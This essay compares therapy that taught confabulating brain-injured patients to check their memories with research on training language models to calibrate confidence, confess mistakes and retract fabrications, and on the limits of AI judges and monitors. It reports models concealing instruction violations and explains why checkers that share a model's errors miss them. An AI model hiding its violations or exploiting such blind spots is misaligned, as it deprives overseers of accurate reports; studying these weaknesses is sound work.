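A video can show a stroke patient one specific error. Triviño and colleagues had a broader aim, which was to see whether confabulating patients would begin to check their memories unprompted. Over repeated sessions, they compared everything a patient recalled with the original material. Developers have trained language models in a loosely similar way, by rewarding them for judging their own answers correctly. A patient or a model can also make fewer false statements by saying less, so in both cases it matters whether the errors are replaced by correct statements or omissions.

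### Nine sessions in Granada

The trial took place in a hospital in Granada between 2013 and 2015. Its 20 patients had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and all acted on their false memories. Those who could walk tried to go out or go to work. Some who were paralysed on one side needed restraints because they kept trying to get up and do the housework. Most of the 20 had had a stroke or a head injury, and only three had had the kind of aneurysm that much of the theory is based on.

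Patients had three treatment sessions a week for three weeks. In each session the patient learned 12 items, such as pictures of objects, news stories, photographs of the patient at a wedding, or sentences about the therapist's weekend plans. The therapist asked for the items immediately and again after ten minutes, giving a cue if needed. She also asked whether the patient had seen, heard or imagined each item. After each round she went through the answers and presented the original items again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. She told patients to think before answering, and that giving no answer was better than guessing.

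To measure the effect, the team gave patients a test of three sessions without feedback before the treatment and repeated it afterwards, using material that did not appear in the treatment. Each session had 12 items and two rounds of recall, so a patient could give at most 72 correct answers across the three sessions, but the number of confabulations had no limit. Ten patients had the treatment straight away. The other ten took the test, waited three weeks and took it again, and five of them then had the treatment.

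| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | Non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated at once, before → after | 30.0 → 8.1 | 22.0 → 42.6 | 26.3 → 22.3 |
| Waiting list, before → after the wait | 29.9 → 35.5 | 20.9 → 22.0 | 29.5 → 19.2 |
| Five waiting-list patients, after later treatment | 11.0 | 39.2 | 22.6 |

On average, the treated patients produced about 22 fewer confabulations and 21 more correct answers. They left nearly as many items unanswered as before, which is surprising because the therapist had discouraged guessing. Relatives and therapists reported that, outside the sessions, 13 of the 15 patients who eventually had the treatment stopped acting on false memories, and the other two acted on them at most once a week.

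The patients on the waiting list got slightly worse, confabulating more and leaving fewer items unanswered. Triviño and colleagues suggest that confabulating without correction leads to more confabulation. But these patients saw the same test material twice, so familiarity may have prompted wrong answers the second time, much as in the second run of Schnider's picture task.

### Was the slow check there all along?

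Triviño and colleagues doubt that a destroyed mental process could be rebuilt in three weeks, so they conclude that the slow, deliberate check had survived the injury but the patients were not using it. In their account, doubt triggers this check, for example when two memories compete to answer the same question. In a confabulating patient, one memory prevails without competition, so no doubt arises and the check never starts. The treatment may have given patients a reason to check even when they felt certain.

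The patients' other test results mostly fit this explanation. Before treatment, they scored close to normal on verbal working memory and verbal reasoning, but badly on verbal fluency and planning. Afterwards, the 15 treated patients made far fewer errors on a standard test with a list of 16 words. When recalling the list without cues, they produced an average of 5.4 words that were not on it, down from 11.8. After a long delay, they still recalled only about two of the listed words. Their memory for the list had not improved, but they had become better at keeping false items out. They also sounded less certain about the few confabulations they still produced. These results count against the idea that confabulation is just a by-product of poor memory.

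The increase in correct answers on the trial's own test is harder to explain, since a patient who only learned to reject false memories should have left more blanks. Patients may have rejected their first idea and kept searching until they found a better one. They may also have paid closer attention while learning the items, as the therapist had told them to. The increase was statistically uncertain when patients recalled items without a cue, so it may have depended partly on the therapist's help with the search.

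The argument from speed also has a gap, because patients might have learned a substitute, such as pausing before every answer, while the process that normally triggers a check remained broken. The team did not measure the fast check, but they propose recording brain activity before and after treatment to see whether the early fault persists. Either way, the result counts against Gilboa's later theory, in which a confabulating patient must have a faulty slow check, though not decisively, because most of the Granada patients had different injuries from the aneurysm patients Gilboa studied.

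### How far to trust the trial

The trial was not randomised. A neuropsychologist assigned patients to the two groups in sequence as they arrived. After some waiting-list patients left hospital before their turn for treatment, the team began putting people from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treating people from other towns and villages immediately. The groups had similar test scores at the start, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured. Half the waiting-list patients went home without having the treatment.

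Treated patients also spent nine sessions with a therapist while the others had none, so practice and attention may account for some of the benefit. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the relatives who described the patients' daily lives knew whether treatment had started. The team analysed the results from six patients in each group before completing the sample, and registered the trial only after seeing the outcome.

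Only five patients had a follow-up test. Three were tested after three months and averaged 14.7 confabulations, with wide differences between them. One patient had none after nine months, and another had six after 18 months. The benefit can evidently last, but these results don't show how often it does.

Still, confabulations fell by nearly three-quarters in people who had been confabulating for months, and the waiting-list patients improved only after they were treated, so chance or natural recovery is unlikely to explain the improvement. It is much less clear which part of the treatment worked. The trial also excluded patients who confabulate spontaneously but not in answer to questions, so it is unclear whether the treatment would help them.

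### Other attempts to treat confabulation

Triviño and colleagues based their method on two single cases. In 2000, Dayus and Van den Broek treated a man who swore often and confabulated. They gave him a hand-held clicker to press whenever he noticed himself swearing, and rewarded him for using it. Over 51 sessions in three months, both his swearing and his confabulations decreased. If the training caused both changes, practice at monitoring his swearing had carried over to his confabulation. In 2002, a patient treated by Del Grosso and colleagues recorded his confabulations in a diary, and they confronted him with what had really happened. He improved over 76 sessions in three months, but he was having conventional rehabilitation at the same time.

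Relatives often correct confabulating patients too, usually without success. Triviño and colleagues point out that relatives seldom have proof, patients tend to defend one false claim with another, and a therapist has more authority. They also think inconsistent correction can strengthen a confabulation. This could explain why months of arguments at home achieved less than nine sessions in which the therapist always produced the evidence.

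There is little other research. *Interventions for confabulation*, a review by Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, found 11 studies, most of them methodologically poor. The Granada team has registered a larger trial, with 57 participants in three groups according to Veeva's *Neuropsychological rehabilitation of spontaneous confabulation*. According to trials.co, the comparison groups are healthy people and brain-injured patients who do not confabulate, and both take the test only once. That design can show how close treated patients come to normal scores, but because it has no group of untreated confabulators, it is weaker than the original trial at ruling out practice or recovery as causes of improvement.

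### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

A developer can correct a model far more often than a therapist can correct a patient, by training it on thousands of questions with known answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, like most benchmarks, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the model state its confidence as well and subtracted a penalty for getting that wrong:

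reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. Going down to 30% brings the average back to 0.27. In general, if the answer has a chance p of being right,

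average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The first term grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues note that earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the new rule, that earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success would earn on average. With a common logarithmic penalty, however, the model could do better by being deliberately wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at best an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

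The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, a calibration error of 0 is perfect, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

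| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other tests: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tests: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other tests: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

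On HotpotQA, the penalty produced no more correct answers than ordinary training did. The model still answered instead of abstaining, but it gave many of its wrong answers a lower confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.69, so a cut-off strict enough to catch most errors would also discard many right answers.

Much of the gain carried over to other subjects, and the higher AUROC there shows that the model had not simply become less confident overall. It may have learned to recognise questions that look difficult. Ackerman controlled for this in the Delegate Game, but Damani and colleagues did not. They also acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar subjects often remains high, and that the model can give high confidence to contradictory answers.

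Training on mathematics carried over less well to other subjects, where the AUROC was 0.60 and accuracy was 50.9%, slightly below the 52.5% that ordinary training achieved. In one version, the team first trained the model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. That raised the AUROC on other subjects to 0.66 but lowered accuracy to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, researchers have not settled whether self-monitoring in models is one general skill or several specific ones. The results so far are compatible with something in between. They are at least more encouraging than those of Izawa's adapter, which learned to report one kind of rounding and failed on others.

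Damani and colleagues also tested whether telling the model to think about its uncertainty was enough. After ordinary training, that instruction reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the confidence penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Feedback on errors therefore improved calibration much more than an instruction to be careful. The Granada trial combined feedback with instruction, so it can't show whether the same is true of patients.

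The method is still in use. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same kind of penalty with confidence statements taken from both the model's reasoning and its answer.

### Rewarding a model for knowing how sure it is

Gabrielle Liu, who led the survey, pursued a different goal with Caciularu and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They trained models to state a confidence that matches how consistently the models give an answer. If a model names G12C as sotorasib's target in 60% of its attempts and G12D in the rest, it should state about 60% confidence in G12C. A reader who sees only one attempt could then tell that the model's answer varies.

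However, a model can be consistent but wrong. If it gives the same wrong birthday every time, it would meet this goal by being completely sure of that answer. Other parts of the reward, for correct answers and for confidence that matches the facts, partly counteract this. But confabulating patients already meet the main goal, because they sincerely report how certain they feel.

Liu and colleagues added a second layer of self-assessment. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer, then predicts what share of those figures will match its consistency. The software works out the true share and calculates

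Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

If eight figures out of ten match and the model predicted six, Z is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If it predicted only one, Z is 0.51. When an answer's confidence figures match better than average for that question, the training gives the answer extra weight, multiplied by 1 + Z, which would be 1.96 for the prediction of six and 1.51 for the prediction of one. The training therefore rewards the model most when its confidence figures are faithful and it correctly predicts that they are.

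The team trained several small models on 2,000 factual questions from the PopQA collection and tested them on ten collections. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated confidence and consistency, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83. The improvement held across all ten collections, including mathematics. Training on mathematics or unanswerable questions instead gave almost the same results, so the skill seems to transfer well.

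The extra layer's own contribution is less certain. The reported improvement of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, whose average had fallen slightly under standard training, to 0.51. Llama reached 0.77 with standard training, and the extra layer added only 0.07. The choice of training questions also made a large difference. The team normally used the questions on which the model rated its own honesty about uncertainty highest and lowest. With random questions, Qwen still scored 0.76 for faithfulness, but its accuracy was only 23%, compared with 57% for the full method.

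Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, but it reached 40% with standard training, so little of the gain came from self-assessment. Qwen's accuracy was 57%, compared with 59% with standard training. The method mainly changes how errors are worded. In a second step, another model rewrites the answer and turns the numbers into phrases that express doubt. These phrases may lead a reader to look a claim up, but they don't make the claim more likely to be true.

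### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit its mistakes by removing the incentive to hide them. After answering, the model gets a second prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and report any doubts. A separate judging model scores this confession for honesty and completeness. The score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

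In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as though it had counted the words. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The first example is probably closer to the truth, because the tests were meant to cause violations.

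The method is well suited to shortcuts that leave some trace in the model's own output, but less suited to fabrication. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognise its mistake. Mrs. B would likewise have had nothing to confess about her reception, because she believed it was real.

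OpenAI trained a model to confess on a fairly small scale and tested it on kinds of problem that differed from its training, including fabrication, so the habit of confessing seems to transfer. A confession comes after the answer, so it doesn't replace an error with a right answer or an abstention. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

### Learning to check a proof

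Self-checking has corrected errors more successfully in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from a problem with how models assess their own proofs. When a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. But it could improve the proof once someone pointed out the flaws.

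The team first trained the separate checker, called a verifier. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward depended on how close its scores came to theirs, so it could be rewarded for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it described. The team therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the reported flaws were real. Using this checker in training raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker itself, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

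The model that writes the proofs then had to assess each one itself. Provided that it used the right format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong. Admitting failure is therefore better than bluffing, and finding and repairing the flaw before finishing is better still.

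In this case, the model did correct many of its errors. When Shao and colleagues let it revise its proofs up to seven times using its own criticism, average scores rose substantially on problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When it made 32 separate attempts, the proofs it rated highest were much better than average. On the hardest problems, it generated 64 proofs at a time, checked each one 64 times and repeated the cycle for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

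Mathematicians marked the competition proofs, but the verifier marked the revision experiments. Since the team built the proof-writing model from a version of the verifier, the two may miss the same errors, and their agreement may make the self-assessments look better than they are. Training also made the model better at writing proofs, so the competition results don't isolate the value of self-checking.

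In the last two rounds, the verifier took over producing its own training labels. The software ran it many times on each new proof, then ran further checks on any flaws it reported. If enough reports of the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score, and if no check found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The team found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and it would have nothing to check in an isolated fact such as a birthday.

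### Learning to retract or correct a fact

Factual errors need a different source of feedback. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes on the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro first searched the web and labelled the claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Goodfire trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was fabricated. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's judgements of earlier repairs, scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores formed the main part of the reward. Using probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as asking Gemini to judge every repair.

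The full system reduced fabrication by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model fabricating less in its original text. Another 35 came from inserting repairs into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the repairs themselves, minus any new errors they introduced.

Much of this reduction did not require training. Prasad and colleagues found a total reduction of roughly 31% when they used the same probes and inserted repairs with the original Gemma. The full system also generated 32 possible repairs for each suspect claim and used the probes to choose the best. A developer who removed the probes after training would keep only the 10% reduction.

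The paper reports that the trained model still produced fabrications and that the monitoring probes caught 56% of them. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Overall, it corrected about 12% of its fabrications and properly retracted about 20%. Retractions were more common than corrections even though the training was set to favour corrections by 60 to 40. This makes sense if the model often has enough information to doubt a claim but not enough to replace it.

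The model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its 10% reduction did not come from saying less. With repairs inserted, the number fell to 59.1, so some of the larger reduction may reflect greater caution. It is uncertain whether the results would carry over to new domains, because the 999 test questions, though new, came from the same collection as the training questions and covered the same eight areas, such as medicine, law and history. Gemini also judged the final results, so any systematic mistakes in its labels would have affected both training and testing. Rewarding a model for a probe's reading can also make that reading less reliable.

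One comparison bears directly on whether a model has a check that it doesn't use. The team generated 256 possible repairs for each fabrication and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations contained information about which repairs were good that its ratings did not reflect. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had learned from Gemini's judgements, which Gemma's ratings did not draw on.

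Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, gives some possible reasons why a model might not use such information. The model may not take a request as asking for facts, since people also ask models for fiction. Post-training may have rewarded confident invention. Or the parts of the model that assess a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that produce the text. Triviño and colleagues propose something similar to this last possibility for their patients, whose slow check still worked but never started. If this explanation is right, training can help by putting an existing check to use. But it can't do this for a fact the model never learned, so the model can then at best retract its claim.

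## When must the check come from outside?

A check can catch an error only if it draws on something the answer did not already reflect. A missing fact is the extreme case, since training can't help a model correct a birthday it never learned. Fleming and Daw (2017) express this idea mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Their model describes people making simple choices, but the mathematics applies to any system that answers and then judges its answer.

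### Two readings of the same evidence

Suppose someone has to say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In the model, the true direction d is −1 for left and 1 for right, and the brain produces two noisy readings of it:

X_act = d + noise that affects the choice

X_conf = d + noise that affects the confidence

She answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that this choice was correct, given X_conf and the choice. The correlation between the two kinds of noise is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

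If the two readings are identical, she can feel unsure of her choice but can't conclude that it was probably wrong, because a reading that favoured "left" would already have made her answer "left". Her confidence can fall to 50% but no lower. To detect an error, she needs X_conf to contain evidence that X_act did not. This evidence might come through a separate pathway in the brain or arrive after she has answered. Fleming and Daw point out that judging her own choice then requires the same calculation as judging someone else's.

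A check that can't detect errors in this strict sense may still be useful. If a model is 55% confident in some answers and 95% confident in others, and those figures are accurate, a reader can tell which answers to look up.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator and a critic answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. The critic flags the generator's answer whenever its own differs. If the noise in their answers is normally distributed, its correlation affects the results as follows.

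| Correlation of the noise | Errors caught | Right answers wrongly flagged | Error rate of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 6% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Suppose the generator and the critic are each wrong on 20% of the questions. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, so the critic misses a fifth of the generator's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 8.7%, and the critic misses 44% of the errors. With a correlation of 1, the critic never disagrees with the generator and catches none of its errors, although it is still right on 80% of the questions.

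If this critic flags any answers, exactly half of its flags are right, because it and the generator are equally accurate, so only the generator is wrong as often as only the critic is. Replacing every flagged answer with the critic's would therefore leave accuracy at 80%. The flags show which answers to check, but deciding whether those answers are right takes a more accurate critic or further evidence.

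Unlike this simple critic, Fleming and Daw's ideal observer treats the choice itself as evidence. In one of their simulations, it gave a choice about a 70% chance of being right even when its own reading favoured neither side. It would therefore flag fewer right answers than the critic, but also miss more errors.

On this account, whether a check's errors differ from the model's matters more than whether the check sits inside or outside the model. A second model trained on much the same text may catch few of the errors the first one misses, while a probe on the first model's activations may catch some.

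### Do other models make different mistakes?

Developers often use one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In a collection of answers from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another collection, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

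Random picking is a low standard of comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers would also often choose the same one. But shared mistakes weaken a check just as much when they come from tempting options as when they come from shared training. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

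Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would count as only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

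All nine models on the panel agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two further sets of questions the best member clearly beat the panel, though nobody could have identified that member without knowing the answers.

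People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be on questions where the majority's answer is debatable. This can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, but newer ones may not do better if more accurate models share more errors.

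### Accuracy as well as independence

A critic can also improve by making fewer mistakes of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. They define false agreement as two checkers accepting the same false claim, and its rate is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts and r is the correlation between their errors. Two rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.3 give 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088. This is close to the second row of the table above, because a noise correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of only about 0.3.

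Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five collections of true and false claims, using probes as well as the models' own answers. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the false agreement came from the first term of the formula, which changing families reduces only if the new model is also more accurate.

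When the team used the models' answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. When it used probes, with the overall rate of acceptance held equal, they both accepted 9.1%. The whole improvement came from accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated between models as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The team had trained the probes on labelled claims, an advantage the answers did not have.

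This weakens the case for probes as an independent check but doesn't settle it, because the experiment compared probes on two different models. A developer who wants a model to monitor itself needs to know how often a probe misses errors in that same model's answers. Goodfire's comparison is closer to this, since using probes on Gemma to choose repairs gave better results than using Gemma's own written ratings. Kim and colleagues' rephrasing study also found that reading a model's internal states was better than relying on its words for detecting errors that no rephrasing corrected. In both cases the signal came from inside the model, but Goodfire's probes were trained on labels based on web searches, so part of what they added came from outside.

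One check needs no labels. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with each claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found such contradictions in between 30% and 78% of the cases where two models agreed on a false answer, depending on the collection. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers did not contradict each other. Mrs. B's account of her reception could pass the same test if she also denied having spent the evening in hospital.

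### What a retrieved document adds

An external check uses information or machinery that the answering model lacks. The simplest is a document search, which can supply a birthday the model never learned. But methods that supply outside knowledge corrected few of the errors that persisted through every rephrasing. Kim and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the material contains the specific fact the model lacks. These methods intervened at similar rates whether the model lacked the fact, had it but failed to produce it, or had expressed doubt. Stronger models with better search tools may do considerably better than the two small models in that study.

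A search can also work well as a critic. The web searches that Obeso and colleagues used to label entities caught slightly more errors than the fully independent critic in the example, with fewer false alarms. But the planted errors were in Wikipedia passages, so the correct details were easy to find online. A search would find much less about an obscure person or an unpublished result.

Documents can also be wrong, and a model may accept their errors, as the Llama model did with The Hague. If language models wrote the documents, their errors may match those of the model that consults them.

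### What running code adds

DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a one-line program would have returned 1. The program compares the letters one by one, which is nothing like predicting the next token, so it is unlikely to make the same mistake. Running code is also a good way to find arithmetic errors and programs that crash.

It is much less useful when a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, an online shop that accepts a single-use discount code twice will not crash. A test can catch the error only if it includes the rule that each code works once. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, it can leave that rule out of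 both. Anthropic tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models and got the best results from the simplest methods.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. The proof has to be in a formal language such as Lean, which leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that fabrication does no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. In terms of the example, the checker is a critic that makes almost no errors, so it has almost none to share with the generator.

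Computer checking lets people rely on proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and people took months to check it.

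The same approach works on software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

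EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, they guarantee that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that the program does what its users want, so the shop that accepts a code twice could pass.

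The value of a checked proof depends on the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same experience. Most of the human work in that project went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds because no proof can show that a formal statement means what its author intended.

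A theorem stated in a few lines is easy to review, but Succinct warns that a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check because it is very short and Lean's mathematical library already contained a version for comparison. The project also ran the proof through a second, independently written checker in case the first was faulty.

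None of this would help establish which mutation sotorasib targets. The answer depends on chemistry and has to be found by experiment, and a formal proof could derive it only from assumptions that already contained it.

### What human review adds

People are often the last check because they know what a program is for or what a statement should mean. Anthropic has outside security firms sort through the vulnerabilities Claude finds in open-source software and notify its maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). This limits how many false alarms reach the maintainers, but it takes experts' time.

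Human reviewers may also share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers per question from the pool of 100, so the estimate can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes. The "right" answers also came from this pool, which may favour the human panels.

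Reviewers miss errors when they don't know the facts or have no reason to doubt what they read. The radiologist had medical training but no information about why the confabulating patient was there, and believed what the patient said. A reviewer who reads a plausible reference without looking it up is in the same position.

### Is an outside check always necessary?

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, argues that language models cannot detect their own fabrications, even in principle. Borrill reasons that because a model writes one token at a time, it can't revise an earlier token in light of a later one or check the text against the truth before committing to it. On this view, the architecture leads models to fabricate, and only an outside observer can detect the fabrications. Borrill finds the same pattern in email, cloud storage and human memory, but reports no experiments.

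Borrill's argument centers on patients with Korsakoff syndrome. In this account, damage to the hippocampus stops them from storing new memories, their brains fill the gaps with stories they fully believe, and a caregiver has to identify the errors. Borrill calls the parallel with language models "formal" rather than metaphorical.

This explanation fits some patients, such as C, who had the syndrome and seemed to fill gaps. But most of the clinical evidence counts against gap-filling as a general explanation of confabulation. Its anatomical basis is also doubtful if, as Dalla Barba and La Corte argue, confabulators need at least part of the hippocampus to be working.

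Correction by caregivers also matters less than the argument requires. Patients in the Granada trial needed a therapist's feedback during treatment, but afterward they confabulated less even when nobody was correcting them.

A more basic problem is that Borrill extends the pattern to all human memory, claiming that it has no check against reality. After her aneurysm burst, the psychiatrist left a meeting to see patients she had stopped treating years earlier. Healthy people also misremember, but they seldom make mistakes like this. If nobody's memory had a check against reality, it would be hard to explain what she lost. Borrill also grants that slow, deliberate thinking can compare a conclusion with the evidence and revise it.

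Language models can do some of this too. They can't erase a token, but they compute each new one from everything written so far, including any mistake, so they can write a correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong answers to satisfiability problems this way, without any outside information. A correction in written reasoning can come before the answer the user relies on, even though, as Borrill objects, each step is final before the next begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku provided a different kind of counterexample when it refused to name a sport for Michael Batkin, because it avoided a fabrication before writing one.

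A model can't reliably state a fact it has no information about, whatever order it writes its words in. Producing a whole sentence at once wouldn't help a program give Adam Kalai's birthday if it had never received the date. A program that looked the date up in a reliable database could write it one digit at a time and be right. If nothing in the model distinguishes the true date from the other 364, the model may still be able to detect that it lacks the information, but the date has to come from outside.
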